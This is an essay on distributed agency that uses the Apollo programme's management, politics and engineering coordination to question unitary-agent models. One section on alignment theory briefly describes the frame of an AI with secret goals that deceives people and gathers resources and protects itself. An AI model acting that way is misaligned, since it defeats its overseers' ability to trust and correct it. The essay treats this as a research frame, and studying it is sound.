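# Distributed agency: how the Apollo moon landing was achieved without a single agent in charge, and what that implies for theories of agents

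## What distributed agency means, and the assumption it questions

Distributed agency is goal-directed planning and action spread over many people, organisations and machines, none of which holds the whole plan. The Apollo programme, which landed twelve American astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, is a large and well-documented example. A president set the goal, NASA engineers chose the route, and private companies designed and built most of the hardware. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay on how people might organise advanced AI, Eric Drexler (2026) points out that in projects of this kind no single person understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole, yet the spacecraft reach the Moon.

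People usually think of a plan as belonging to a planner, someone who wants a result, works out how to get it, and acts. Many theories of intelligent agents make the same assumption, including those that researchers use to reason about the dangers of powerful AI. Apollo is puzzling on this view because it had a plan and achieved its goal, but it is hard to identify the planner.

### Apollo in outline

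The United States began the programme in response to Soviet successes in space. Its main events were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 1961 | President John F. Kennedy asks Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon, and returning him safely, before the decade ends |
| Late 1961 | NASA awards contracts for the rocket stages, the spacecraft and its guidance system, and decides to build a new centre near Houston |
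| 1962 | NASA chooses lunar orbit rendezvous: a small lander leaves the main spacecraft in orbit round the Moon and later rejoins it |
| November 1963 | Lyndon Johnson becomes president after Kennedy's assassination |
| 1965–66 | Crews of the two-man Gemini spacecraft practise meeting and docking in orbit |
| January 1967 | A fire in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad kills three astronauts |
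| November 1967 | The complete Saturn V rocket flies for the first time, without a crew |
| October 1968 | Apollo 7 carries the programme's first crew into Earth orbit |
| December 1968 | Apollo 8 carries three men round the Moon |
| 20 July 1969 | Apollo 11 lands |
| April 1970 | An oxygen tank ruptures on Apollo 13; the crew use the lander as a lifeboat and return alive |
| December 1972 | Apollo 17 makes the last landing |

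NASA's headquarters in Washington was the top level of the organisation. James Webb, a lawyer who had been President Truman's budget director, ran the agency from 1961 until October 1968 and concentrated on the White House and Congress. Robert Seamans, an engineer, acted as general manager. In *Managing America to the Moon*, the political scientist W. Henry Lambright describes these two and the physicist Hugh Dryden as a triad that made the most important decisions together, with Webb clearly dominant. Below them, the Office of Manned Space Flight oversaw every project that put people into space. George Mueller directed this office from 1963, and Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, directed Apollo under him. George Low was deputy director of the Houston centre until the fire of 1967, then took charge of the spacecraft.

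Three field centres, NASA's own laboratories, did the agency's technical work on human spaceflight. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston developed the spacecraft and trained the astronauts. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, developed the rockets under Wernher von Braun, who had led Germany's wartime rocket team. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida handled launches. The centres' staff came from different traditions, but Lambright notes that von Braun's rocket builders and the veterans of NASA's aeronautical predecessor both liked to make hardware themselves. Headquarters had to push them to manage other people's work. Headquarters' own systems engineers, whom NASA had recruited mainly from industry and the Air Force, were used to contracting out.

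Prime contractors, firms that each made a major part under direct contract to NASA and hired their own subcontractors, did most of the building. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. North American also built the spacecraft that took the crew to lunar orbit and back, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed the guidance system. Grumman built the lander, and Joseph Gavin directed as many as 7,500 people there.

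Historians give different figures for Apollo's size. Lambright puts the cost at 24 billion dollars and the workforce at 400,000 at its height. Stephen Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo*, a history of how American and European space programmes managed their work, gives more than 19 billion dollars and 300,000 people, working for 20,000 contractors and 200 universities in 80 countries. The costs are compatible, since Johnson stops counting at the first landing. The headcounts are harder to reconcile, because Lambright's covers the entire "NASA system", including projects other than Apollo, and Johnson qualifies his with "purportedly". Both headcounts are best read as orders of magnitude. Webb liked to point out that 90 to 95 per cent of the Apollo work was done outside government. If that proportion held for the full 24 billion dollars, NASA itself spent between 1.2 and 2.4 billion.

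Headquarters still had authority over Apollo. It awarded the contracts and could threaten to take work away from a firm. Johnson contrasts this with ELDO, a European organisation that tried to build a rocket out of stages from different countries. ELDO's secretariat could neither award contracts nor direct the engineering, and the member governments withheld data needed to fit the stages together. The British first stage flew well by itself, but every flight that tried to combine stages failed. On 3 July 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off, ELDO's rocket failed for the fourth time running. ELDO was at least as distributed as Apollo, so distribution alone cannot explain why Apollo worked.

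### Agents, plans and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent broadly as a being with the capacity to act. The standard philosophical theory explains action by the agent's mental states. An organisation has no mental states in any obvious sense, so for Apollo it is better to define an agent more loosely, as a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by the goals it pursues and the beliefs it acts on.

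Agency in this sense comes in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break it into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning over time, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has some of these capacities but cannot plan. Chai and Railton add that an organised group of agents may itself be capable of agency.

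A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent selects because it expects them to bring about a goal. The usual mathematical account of how an agent ought to select one uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent weights each number by the probability of that outcome and prefers the action with the highest total:

Expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

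Suppose a traveller must choose between a bus and a taxi to the airport. Catching the flight is worth 100 to her if she takes the bus and 90 if she takes the taxi, because the taxi costs more. Missing it is worth 0 by bus and −10 by taxi. She thinks the bus has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time and the taxi has a 98 per cent chance.

- Bus: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80
- Taxi: 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × (−10) = 88

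She takes the taxi. If she then learns that the roadworks have ended and the bus is 95 per cent reliable, its expected utility rises to 95 and she takes the bus. Only her beliefs have changed, not her utilities. The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, so doubling them all or adding ten to each would not change her choices. Choices are coherent when a single utility function can describe them, and several related theorems state the conditions for this.

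Describing a system as maximising a utility function is uninformative unless the function rules out some behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes this precise for causal models, which represent a system as variables that influence one another. If a utility function is allowed to give every outcome the same value, then every action is optimal and every variable in the model counts as an agent, whatever it does. Anyone who claims that Apollo maximised a utility function therefore has to say what Apollo would not have done.

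The traveller is a unitary agent, meaning that a single, indivisible decision-maker has the goals, makes the plans and carries them out. She holds the utilities, estimates the odds, picks the plan and gets into the taxi. In Apollo, different people did these jobs, often in different cities.

### Why alignment theory starts from one agent

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and much of its theory has modelled a powerful AI as a unitary agent with a single utility function. As Drexler describes this frame in an essay, the AI has internal, perhaps secret, goals and plans, carries out the actions itself, and confronts people as a potentially deceptive opponent. He calls the frame productive but proposes replacing it with "open agencies", in which separate systems plan, criticise and carry out tasks.

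Researchers had understandable reasons to adopt this assumption. Companies train and deploy AI models one at a time, and *Artificial Organisations* (2026) calls the focus on single systems natural for that reason. Expected utility theory was also already developed in economics and game theory, and it yields definite conclusions. For example, an agent that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, whatever the goal was. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that such analyses are often correct when their conditions hold, but he doubts that those conditions come with high capability. He suspects that biology has misled people, because every intelligence they have known evolved in creatures that had to preserve themselves.

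Some people also expect a single agent to win in the end. Richard Ngo's *distributed vs centralized agents* contrasts robust distributed agents with efficient centralised ones, and one reader replied that a world of many competing AIs could not last. The reader argued that the first AI able to stop its rivals from advancing would do so, and that AIs of equal strength would combine against the rest. If so, the unitary model describes where AI is heading even if it fits today's systems badly.

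AI research has not always worked from this picture. The chapter *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2018, revised 2026) recounts that the field set out to reproduce the human mind as one monolithic program and retreated when the approach did not scale. Some researchers turned to narrow skills such as chess. Others designed organisations of specialised components that would look like one intelligent agent from outside. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, worked partly this way, with many question-answering components competing to produce the highest-scoring response. Watson resembles present-day systems in which several language models criticise and refine one another's output, though Boer and Sileno observe that a central program often still directs the work in these systems.

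The recent objection to the unitary model comes from the study of institutions. *Artificial Organisations* calls the model an individualist assumption that human institutions gave up long ago. These institutions use separated duties, hostile review and audits to get dependable results even when their members do not reliably share the organisation's goals. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) extends the point to large populations of AI agents, whose alignment will depend on the rules they interact under as well as on each model. It also warns that institutions can improve collective performance without directing it to desirable ends.

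### Where the term comes from

The phrase "distributed agency" comes from the sociology of technology. Scholars such as Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and Thomas Hughes had argued that machines and people shape events together, and that studying either alone misses how things get done. In *Technik als verteilte Aktion* (2002), the German sociologist Werner Rammert wrote of "distributed action" among people, machines and signs. By 2005, "distributed agency" had appeared in a chapter title in *Inside the Politics of Technology*, a collection that Hans Harbers introduced.

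Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, explains distributed agency by asking who flies an Airbus full of tourists to Tenerife. The pilot relies on a co-pilot and ground controllers, the airline chose the route and departure time, and software steers the aircraft for most of the journey. Rammert concludes that agency is distributed among all of them, though not equally. He distinguishes three levels of agency. At the lowest, a thing merely has effects, at the next it can select among options, and at the highest people explain what it does by attributing intentions to it.

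N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman's *Distributed Agency* (2017) brought the term into anthropology, linguistics, law and several other fields. Its 25 chapters treat agency as something people can spread across bodies, objects, places and times. Rossi and Zinken (2017), in *Social agency and grammar*, observe that even asking someone to pass the salt distributes agency, and that the wording of the request affects how. Zuckerman (2017), in *Disrupting Agents, Distributing Agency*, filmed men in Laos gambling on pétanque, a game like bowls, and found that players and spectators decided after a missed throw whether a heckler had caused it. People also assign credit and blame for Apollo after the event, so Kennedy's or von Braun's fame is weak evidence of how much either man controlled.

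### Divided work, divided knowledge, divided aims

Calling Apollo distributed can mean that its work, its knowledge or its aims were divided. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Each also concerns a different part of the unitary model. The first is about who acts, the second is about beliefs and plans, and the third is about the utility function.

Nobody disputes that the work was divided, but this is the least interesting of the claims for a theory of agents, because a unitary agent could also divide its work. An architect who draws every detail of a house and hires fifty builders has divided the work but still made the whole plan alone.

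Divided knowledge means that no participant knows everything the plan depends on. Some of this division came from the engineering. Johnson describes how the vibration of a rocket engine loosened joints and broke electrical equipment all over the vehicle, a problem that no structural, propulsion or electrical engineer could solve alone. Knowledge was also divided in management. In 1965 Phillips wrote a severe report on North American's performance. Its message grew milder as it passed from him to Mueller and on to Seamans, and according to Lambright, Webb, the head of the agency, did not know of the report until after the fire. Unlike an architect with fifty builders, who can at least look at the drawings, Webb lacked a fact that mattered greatly to his own programme.

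The claim that the aims were divided is the most open to challenge. Kennedy wanted a bold answer to Soviet prestige, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted control of Gemini for military reconnaissance, and many scientists complained that the programme had little to do with science. Yet the engineers whom Smithsonian Magazine interviewed decades later spoke of a perfectly clear goal, and Lambright himself says that headquarters, centres and contractors shared the goal of reaching the Moon. Both accounts can be true, because people can agree on a target and still disagree about nearly everything else. Two managers who both want a landing in 1969 may disagree about whether a safer landing in 1971 would be better than a riskier one on time, or whether either is worth cutting another programme's budget. A utility function has to rank all of these outcomes, and people who agree on the best one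 can still rank the others differently.

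## How people who wanted different things held one goal

President Kennedy and the head of NASA disagreed about why they were going to the Moon. On 21 November 1962, eighteen months after asking Congress for a Moon landing, Kennedy met NASA's leaders and his budget advisers at the White House. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting at the White House on Human Spaceflight*, the press had reported that the agency was neglecting Apollo, and NASA might also need another $400 million. Kennedy secretly recorded the meeting, and the disagreement can be heard on the tape, which was not public until August 2001.

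### The White House meeting

Brainerd Holmes, who had directed NASA's human spaceflight since October 1961, made the request for money. In the JFK Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Holmes gives October 1967 as the date of the first landing on existing funds, and May 1967 if NASA received about 427 million dollars more that year. Webb doubted that the money would bring the landing forward much. Seamans explained that the dates were for managing the work, and that people had to believe they could meet them but nobody could guarantee them. Dryden pointed out that NASA had scheduled 18 to 24 months for Mercury, its first programme to put a man in space, and that it had taken 39.

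Kennedy and Webb disagreed about whether extra money would speed up the schedule or keep it from slipping. Kennedy had heard that the schedule would slip without the money, and NASA historians write that Holmes privately feared this. Webb replied that he, Dryden and Seamans had never approved the earlier dates, so missing them would not be a delay. He traced the dates to a visit and speech by Kennedy, which had convinced Holmes and others that the president wanted to move faster. Holmes and the others asked contractors how quickly they could work if money were no limit, and people began to treat the answers as a schedule.

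Kennedy then asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority. Webb said no, but called it "one of the top-priority programs". Kennedy disagreed, saying that the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two political systems. Losing by six months would be very serious, he said, while other work such as weather satellites could wait. He added that without the race the country should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space". Webb wanted what he called pre-eminence in space, which included powerful rockets, a broad scientific programme and universities that trained people for both. He also thought it was dangerous to call the landing the top priority before anyone knew whether people could function in weightlessness for long enough. When he warned that he would lose supporters in industry and the universities, Kennedy asked who they were and said they were not the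 ones paying.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested dividing the budget according to what the landing required. Research on the Moon's surface would have the same priority as the landing, because nobody knew what the surface was like, while unrelated science could have any priority. Kennedy moved towards this position, saying that programmes essential to the landing were justified and the others were secondary. This wording mattered because it could determine which programmes would pay when Apollo went over budget. Dryden warned that taking a 500-million-dollar overrun out of NASA's other work would wreck that work.

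The tape kept running after Kennedy left. Webb told David Bell, the budget director, that he did not intend to let Holmes expect other programmes to cover his overruns, whatever the president had said that morning. Bell reminded him that they all worked for the president, and that Kennedy put the landing first.

### Webb's letter and Holmes's departure

Kennedy had ended by asking Webb to set out his priorities in writing, and on 30 November Webb replied with a letter he had prepared with Dryden and Seamans. He described the landing as "of highest national priority", which was close to the phrase Kennedy wanted, but wrote that it would not by itself make the United States pre-eminent. He calculated that NASA's major hardware and flight projects outside the lunar programme, together with its university programme, were costing 400 million dollars that year, exactly the amount Holmes was short.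 Cancelling them would end the weather and communications satellites and every planetary flight, and would save much less than 400 million because NASA had already spent part of it. Webb preferred to concentrate on the next year's request, in which the landing would receive 4.6 billion of about 6.2 billion dollars.

Seamans (2005), in *James E. Webb’s Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*, recalls that the letter ended all discussion of a supplement or moving money to reach the Moon sooner. He had helped write the letter, and he misremembers parts of the dispute, including the date of the meeting (he gives 1 November) and Holmes's target year (he gives 1966). But Lambright also reports that Kennedy backed Webb.

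Holmes had asked Webb first for new money from Congress and then for money from NASA's other programmes. When Webb refused both, Holmes went to the press. Reporters had already called him the "Apollo czar", which annoyed Webb, and he had appeared on the cover of *Time* that August. Holmes announced his resignation in June 1963, which *Time* attributed to continued conflicts with Webb. *Some Earthier Problems*, in *Time*, reported that Webb thought Holmes attached too much urgency to the Moon race. George Mueller replaced Holmes.

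Holmes's priorities were closer to Kennedy's than Webb's were, yet Holmes left and Webb stayed. Kennedy had staked his own prestige on NASA, and Webb had told him that the agency would succeed if the two of them worked together, but that he could promise nothing if they did not. Kennedy wanted the landing above all, so he had good reason to keep Webb, who wanted other things as well, provided Webb could deliver it. Apollo 11 landed almost two years after the later of the two dates on Holmes's charts.

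### What each party got

Lambright describes Apollo's supporters as a coalition, a group of parties who back one course of action for different reasons. NASA had been planning Apollo since the Eisenhower years, but Eisenhower did not want it. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy needed a bold project and NASA had one to offer, so the coalition began without the two having to agree on why to go to the Moon.

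Webb did not expect this agreement to last. Before Kennedy's speech, he told Johnson, then vice president, that a landing would need political support for the whole decade. He used the first months of goodwill to sign the main contracts and set up the Houston centre. Johnson later denied that there had ever been a national commitment to reach the Moon. *Bubbles in Society* (Gisler and Sornette, 2008) quotes him as saying that NASA had to justify the programme and obtain the money "year after year".

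Keeping the goal therefore meant giving many people a reason to support it again at each budget. Lambright thinks NASA could defend its choice of sites and contractors on technical grounds, but these choices also won supporters in the regions that benefited. One of these regions was the Houston area, home to Representative Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget. In 1965 Webb told Johnson that NASA had spent $331 million the previous year in 120 cities in states with high unemployment.

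Critics accused NASA of taking scientists and engineers away from other important work. Webb responded with the Sustaining University Program, which funded doctoral fellowships and tied possible opponents in the universities more closely to NASA. He refused to give McNamara control of Gemini but agreed to carry military experiments on its flights. McNamara, who had more important disputes to pursue, accepted this, and the Defense Department gave NASA logistical help and several managers, including Samuel Phillips. When Johnson became president and turned to his Great Society domestic reforms, Webb presented NASA's spending on education and regional development as part of them. Johnson also hoped that civilian spaceflight would offset some of the bad publicity from Vietnam, and he sent astronauts abroad as goodwill ambassadors.

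Most of these benefits were compatible with the landing and with one another. A fellowship did not prevent Thomas's district from having a laboratory, and a military experiment could fly on a spacecraft that NASA was launching anyway. When two parties wanted the same thing, Webb had to refuse someone. He could not spend the same 400 million dollars on both Holmes's schedule and science, or let both NASA and the Air Force run Gemini.

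Webb's dealings with Congress help explain why he turned down extra money in 1962. Senator Kerr would not send a space bill out of his committee until every member supported it, and NASA had so far won unanimous votes in both the Senate and House committees. An emergency request would have forced Kerr to hurry and perhaps to proceed without unanimity. Webb also feared that Congress would see the growing costs as poor management. Unlike Holmes, he had to protect the next year's vote.

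### The strains of 1963 and the end of the coalition

The coalition nearly broke up in 1963. Scientists complained about the cost, and *The New York Times* reported that the lunar programme was in crisis after a study gave the programme about a one in ten chance of succeeding by the end of the decade. On 20 September Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He had suggested this to Nikita Khrushchev in 1961, but Khrushchev had asked for disarmament first.

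The proposal was consistent with what Kennedy had said at the White House. He saw the landing as a means, so he could replace the race with cooperation if that served his foreign policy better. But many others had based their support on the race. Critics in Congress who wanted to cut NASA's budget now had a better argument, and Webb and Thomas had to work hard to defend the budget. It still grew, but Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* puts the cut in NASA's request at more than 10 per cent. The following spring Webb would no longer tell Congress he was confident of a landing within the decade, only that it was possible if everything went well.

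Kennedy, who had proposed sharing the landing, was assassinated that November, and Johnson and Webb could then defend Apollo as a dead president's wish. Webb left NASA in October 1968 partly to win the support of Johnson's successor by handing him a less political agency. Richard Nixon kept Webb's deputy, Thomas Paine, as its head.

When Apollo 11 landed, the people who had wanted to beat the Soviet Union achieved their aim. Within days Gallup found that 53 per cent of Americans opposed setting money aside for a landing on Mars and 39 per cent favoured it. The New Atlantis cites a Harris survey from the following April in which 56 per cent said that the Moon landing had not been worth the money. Paine cancelled the last three planned missions to save money. Scientists had never been enthusiastic about Apollo and were only now getting much from it. The later crews stayed longer, collected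 more rock and eventually included a geologist, Harrison Schmitt. The scientists still had reasons to go to the Moon after the race was won, but those reasons could not attract enough votes to replace the ones that the race had brought.

### Can people share a plan without sharing an aim?

Philosophers of action have tried to say what makes several people's behaviour one joint action. In his theory, Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts from the way individuals plan. Someone who decides to visit her sister in Boston next month has a partial plan. It already rules out a ticket to Paris, but it leaves her to work out later how to get from the airport. Bratman argues that two people share an intention to travel to Boston when five conditions hold:

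1. Each intends that the two of them go.
2. Each intends that they go partly because the other intends it too, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to one another along the way.
4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

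He offers these as sufficient conditions, so people might also act together in other ways. The travellers need not have the same reasons for going.

This describes Kennedy and Webb well. Both intended a landing, and Webb's warning that he could promise nothing unless they worked together is an example of the fourth condition. They also had a partial plan, and in November 1962 they argued about how to fill it in. Webb's remarks to Bell after Kennedy had left the room seem to breach the third and fifth conditions, since he was planning to resist the president without telling him. But nine days later he brought the conflict into the open by writing to Kennedy that he refused to take money from the other programmes.

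Bratman limits his theory to small groups. Shapiro argues in *Massively Shared Agency* (2011) that it cannot cover large ones, where many workers have never heard of one another and few are indispensable. A junior engineer in a workforce of hundreds of thousands cannot sensibly think that everyone else will keep working if and only if he does. Many people in a large project may also not care whether it succeeds.

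Shapiro illustrates this with two house painters. Abel pays Baker 1,000 dollars to scrape off the old paint and pays Charlie the same to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker shrugs, because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have tried to persuade Charlie to stay, or at least told Abel. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, Shapiro thinks the two men will have intentionally painted the house together.

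On Shapiro's account, they share a plan. Someone has designed it so that the group can do the job by following it, and most members accept it, which means that they do their own parts and let others do theirs. They must also settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and know all this about one another. Authority helps because a superior can make people's plans fit together by giving an order, which is quicker than bargaining. In large organisations this authority belongs to an office, so it remains when the person holding the office leaves. Shapiro concedes that sharing an employer does not mean that a bookkeeper in Omaha and a telephone installer in Los Angeles really work together, and prefers to say that they participate in the same activity.

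Much of Apollo fits this account. A machinist could make a valve to specification for his wages without caring where it went, and NASA's offices kept working when Mueller replaced Holmes and Paine replaced Webb. But Kennedy was not like Baker. Although he had little interest in space, he certainly intended the landing and would have cared if North American had quit the project.

Shapiro's account works less well at the top of the programme. Abel can settle a quarrel between his painters because he pays them both. Nobody had that kind of authority over both Kennedy and Congress, so their support depended on bargaining. Apollo also began without the detailed plan that indifferent workers need. When Kennedy announced the goal, NASA had not yet chosen a route to the Moon. Shapiro accepts that a shared plan can be as thin as "we paint the house", but says that the people who fill in the details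 must intend the result, because otherwise they would have no motive to finish the planning. If he is right, Apollo needed people committed to the landing to complete the plan, but could use indifferent people wherever it was detailed enough to follow.

### Was it a bubble?

Gisler and Sornette explain Apollo differently, as a "societal bubble", by which they mean "collective over-enthusiasm as well as unreasonable investments and efforts", together with an unusual willingness to take risks. In their account, a small group of politicians and engineers started the enthusiasm, which then reinforced itself. Public excitement encouraged politicians to spend, and powerful people's support for the programme made it easier for others to follow. They think such bubbles can be good for society, because people in a sober mood would never attempt some valuable things.

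The argument that Apollo was a bubble, driven by over-enthusiasm, fits 1961 well. By July of that year Congress had authorised a space budget 60 per cent higher than Eisenhower had requested in January, with hardly a dissenting vote. Lambright agrees that nobody weighed costs against benefits when Kennedy chose the Moon, and that a brief national consensus gave NASA a year or two to get started. The inflated schedule of 1962 also looks like a small bubble. Kennedy's excitement encouraged Holmes, who asked contractors for their fastest dates, and the press then took up the story. But Webb refused the extra money and Kennedy complained that the spending was wrecking his budget, which is hard to explain if over-enthusiasm was driving the men in charge.

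The polls are a bigger difficulty. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in one poll at the time of the first landing, when 53 per cent did. Gisler and Sornette cite polls from 1964 in which between 64 and 69 per cent favoured landing an American on the Moon. Both findings may be right, since people often like a programme but object to its cost, and Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how the question is worded. For the summer of 1965, however, Gisler and Sornette count as positive the 66 per cent of the public who did not want to cut the space budget. Only 16 per cent wanted to increase it, whereas one would expect people caught up in a mania to want more spaceflight.

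Their evidence about risk is also weaker than it first appears, because the field seems always to have had pilots and researchers who accept danger. The astronaut Gus Grissom said in 1965 that the conquest of space was worth risking one's life, and he died in the Apollo 1 fire two years later. But John Stapp began testing the effects of violent deceleration on himself in 1947, in research that broke his bones and damaged his eyesight. Some of the other astronauts they quote flew on the Space Shuttle, long after the supposed bubble had burst.

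Gisler and Sornette also point to how quickly support collapsed, but a coalition can break up just as quickly once its members have what they wanted. The timing of the decline is more revealing. By their figures, Apollo's yearly budget peaked at $2.97 billion in fiscal 1966 and had fallen to $2.03 billion by 1969. Some of that fall is normal as a project finishes building its hardware. But when the White House surveyed congressional leaders at the end of 1966, it found that they wanted to keep Apollo on track while cutting NASA's spending on anything after it. They kept funding the landing after losing whatever enthusiasm for space they may have had.

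## Dividing the work and making the parts fit

Congress kept funding the landing, and the money went to thousands of firms that had to design parts of the same vehicle at the same time. If every engineer had needed to check each decision with all the others, the work would have stopped. NASA therefore had to divide the vehicle so that separate groups could do most of their work without consulting one another. In 1962, the organisation theorist Herbert Simon explained why this kind of division can save so much time.

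### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so a call can undo his work on hundreds of parts. Hora first makes stable pieces of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger piece, then joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but a call undoes only the one he is working on.

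Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let E(n) be the average number of parts he has to place before he completes a run of n without interruption. He must first complete a run of n − 1 and then place one more part, with a 1 per cent chance of having to start again:

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + 0.01 × E(n), which gives E(n) = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

- Tempus: E(1,000) ≈ 2.3 million placements
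- Hora: 111 × E(10) ≈ 111 × 10.57 ≈ 1,170 placements

At one part per second, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 minutes, while Tempus would need about 27 days without sleep, nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon's rougher estimate is 4,000 times. He assumes that each of Hora's attempts uses five parts, which is the average number lost when the phone interrupts Hora. But nine attempts in ten succeed, and those use all ten parts.

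Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call were one in a thousand, Tempus would need only about one and a half times as many placements as Hora. Dividing a task into parts saves the most work when disruptions are frequent, as they were in Apollo, where engineers kept changing their designs.

Hora's method also requires each piece to hold together on its own and join the others easily. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside, with well-insulated walls between rooms and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature.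 For the first few hours, someone could predict the temperatures in one room while ignoring the others. Over several days, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

This structure also makes it easier to find a design that works. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. NASA's engineers got similar feedback by firing a rocket stage on a test stand, which showed them whether the stage worked before the rest of the rocket was finished. These tests could not reveal faults that appeared only when two parts were joined.

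### Keeping the parts apart

In an essay posted online by the NASA Office of Logic Design, spacecraft manager George Low described how NASA limited such faults. Only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, most of them for the emergency detection system. Engineers could not use fewer because they duplicated circuits for safety and made each module power its own functions. For example, relays in the rocket could fire the motor that pulled the crew clear of a failing launch, but the current came from the spacecraft's batteries. Low's main point was that one person could fully understand this boundary and work out how a change on either side would affect the other. Lunar orbit rendezvous added a separate lander, and engineers kept its connections to the main spacecraft similarly simple.

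Weight was harder to contain, because each rocket stage had to lift everything above it. In Simon's terms, this was an aggregate effect. The engineers designing a stage needed to know only how much heavier the spacecraft had become, not why, so managers could give each group a weight limit and let the group decide how to meet it. These limits could be hard to meet. North American found that removing one of the main spacecraft's three fuel cells would save about 168 kilograms but would require a significantly more reliable design.

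The engineers who built the second stage of the Saturn V had to solve a problem that began in a part of the vehicle others were building. Bilstein (1974) recounts in *The Saturn Management Concept* that the spacecraft became heavier, so NASA ordered weight savings on the second stage, which made it harder to manufacture. One test version broke apart in September 1965, and another exploded in May 1966. Weight was only one of the causes, since the stage was also unusually large and needed new methods of welding and insulation.

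### Agreeing on the boundaries

In engineering, an interface is the boundary where two separately built parts must fit together. It can be a ring of bolts, a voltage, a display that an astronaut has to read, or the order in which two machines act. Mistakes at interfaces are often simple. Johnson writes that when German and Italian engineers first joined their portions of ELDO's rocket, the connecting rings had different diameters. He attributes all but one of ELDO's multi-stage failures to interface problems.

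NASA and its contractors recorded each boundary in an interface control document. Panels of engineers from both sides supplied the dimensions, electrical signals and procedures, and negotiated a version that both could accept. Afterwards neither side could alter it alone. In return, each group could change anything on its own side that left the agreed boundary as it was. Bilstein describes how proposed changes to the Saturn V went to different people according to how far their effects reached:

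| What the change affected | Who decided |
|---|---|
| One stage only | A change board for that project at Marshall |
| The fit with another contractor's hardware | A board at the level of the whole Saturn V programme |
| Another field centre's work | A panel of engineers from the centres |
| A matter on which the panel could not agree | A review board under the Apollo programme director at headquarters |

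This was part of configuration control, the rule that nobody could change an approved design until a board had reviewed the effects on other parts, the cost and the schedule. If a board approved a change, managers had to tell every affected group and make sure they all followed the new design. They also recorded exactly what each contractor had delivered, so they could trace a failed part to its origin.

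Configuration control was among the more centralised parts of Apollo. Low chaired the board for the spacecraft, which met 90 times and approved 1,341 of the 1,697 changes it considered, according to notes on his account in *NASA SP-287* (2023). American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade* describes a dispute after the fire in which Aleck Bond, speaking for a board that reviewed materials, questioned a decision about the spacecraft's cables. Low replied that the highest Apollo managers at NASA and North American had made the decision, and that Bond's board could only recommend. He then required his own board to assess every deviation and send it to Phillips in Washington for final review. Low and Phillips could therefore stop a change that many engineers wanted. But they were mostly judging designs that other people had produced, and Low's board approved about four out of five changes.

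All this was expensive. Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy, thought configuration control had been extremely fruitful given Apollo's huge budget and the consequences of failure, but warned that a project with less money might not be able to afford it. The paperwork also grew until people could not tell which instructions took precedence. The Saturn V office spent several weeks working out an order of priority, then drew a wall chart of it.

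### Tracking the work and finding the right person

An interface document could help two parts fit, but NASA also needed the parts to arrive on time. To schedule the work, it used PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which had become prominent in the Navy's Polaris missile programme. Planners list the events in a project, which events must come before which, and how long each step should take. A computer then finds the longest chain of steps, because any delay along it delays the whole project. Suppose an engine takes twelve weeks to build and test, a tank takes eight, and the stage needs both before it can fire. The tank can be three weeks late without delaying the firing, but every week the engine is late delays it by a week.

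The information for the Saturn V's PERT network came from factories across the country, where technicians' reports went onto computer cards and tapes. The network covered 90,000 key events, which planners condensed into 800 entries on a chart. Managers could use it to estimate how trouble with one exhaust pipe in California would affect a test in Mississippi or a launch in Florida, and then decide where to send more people or money. In 1964 von Braun called PERT the best source of information on the state of the hardware.

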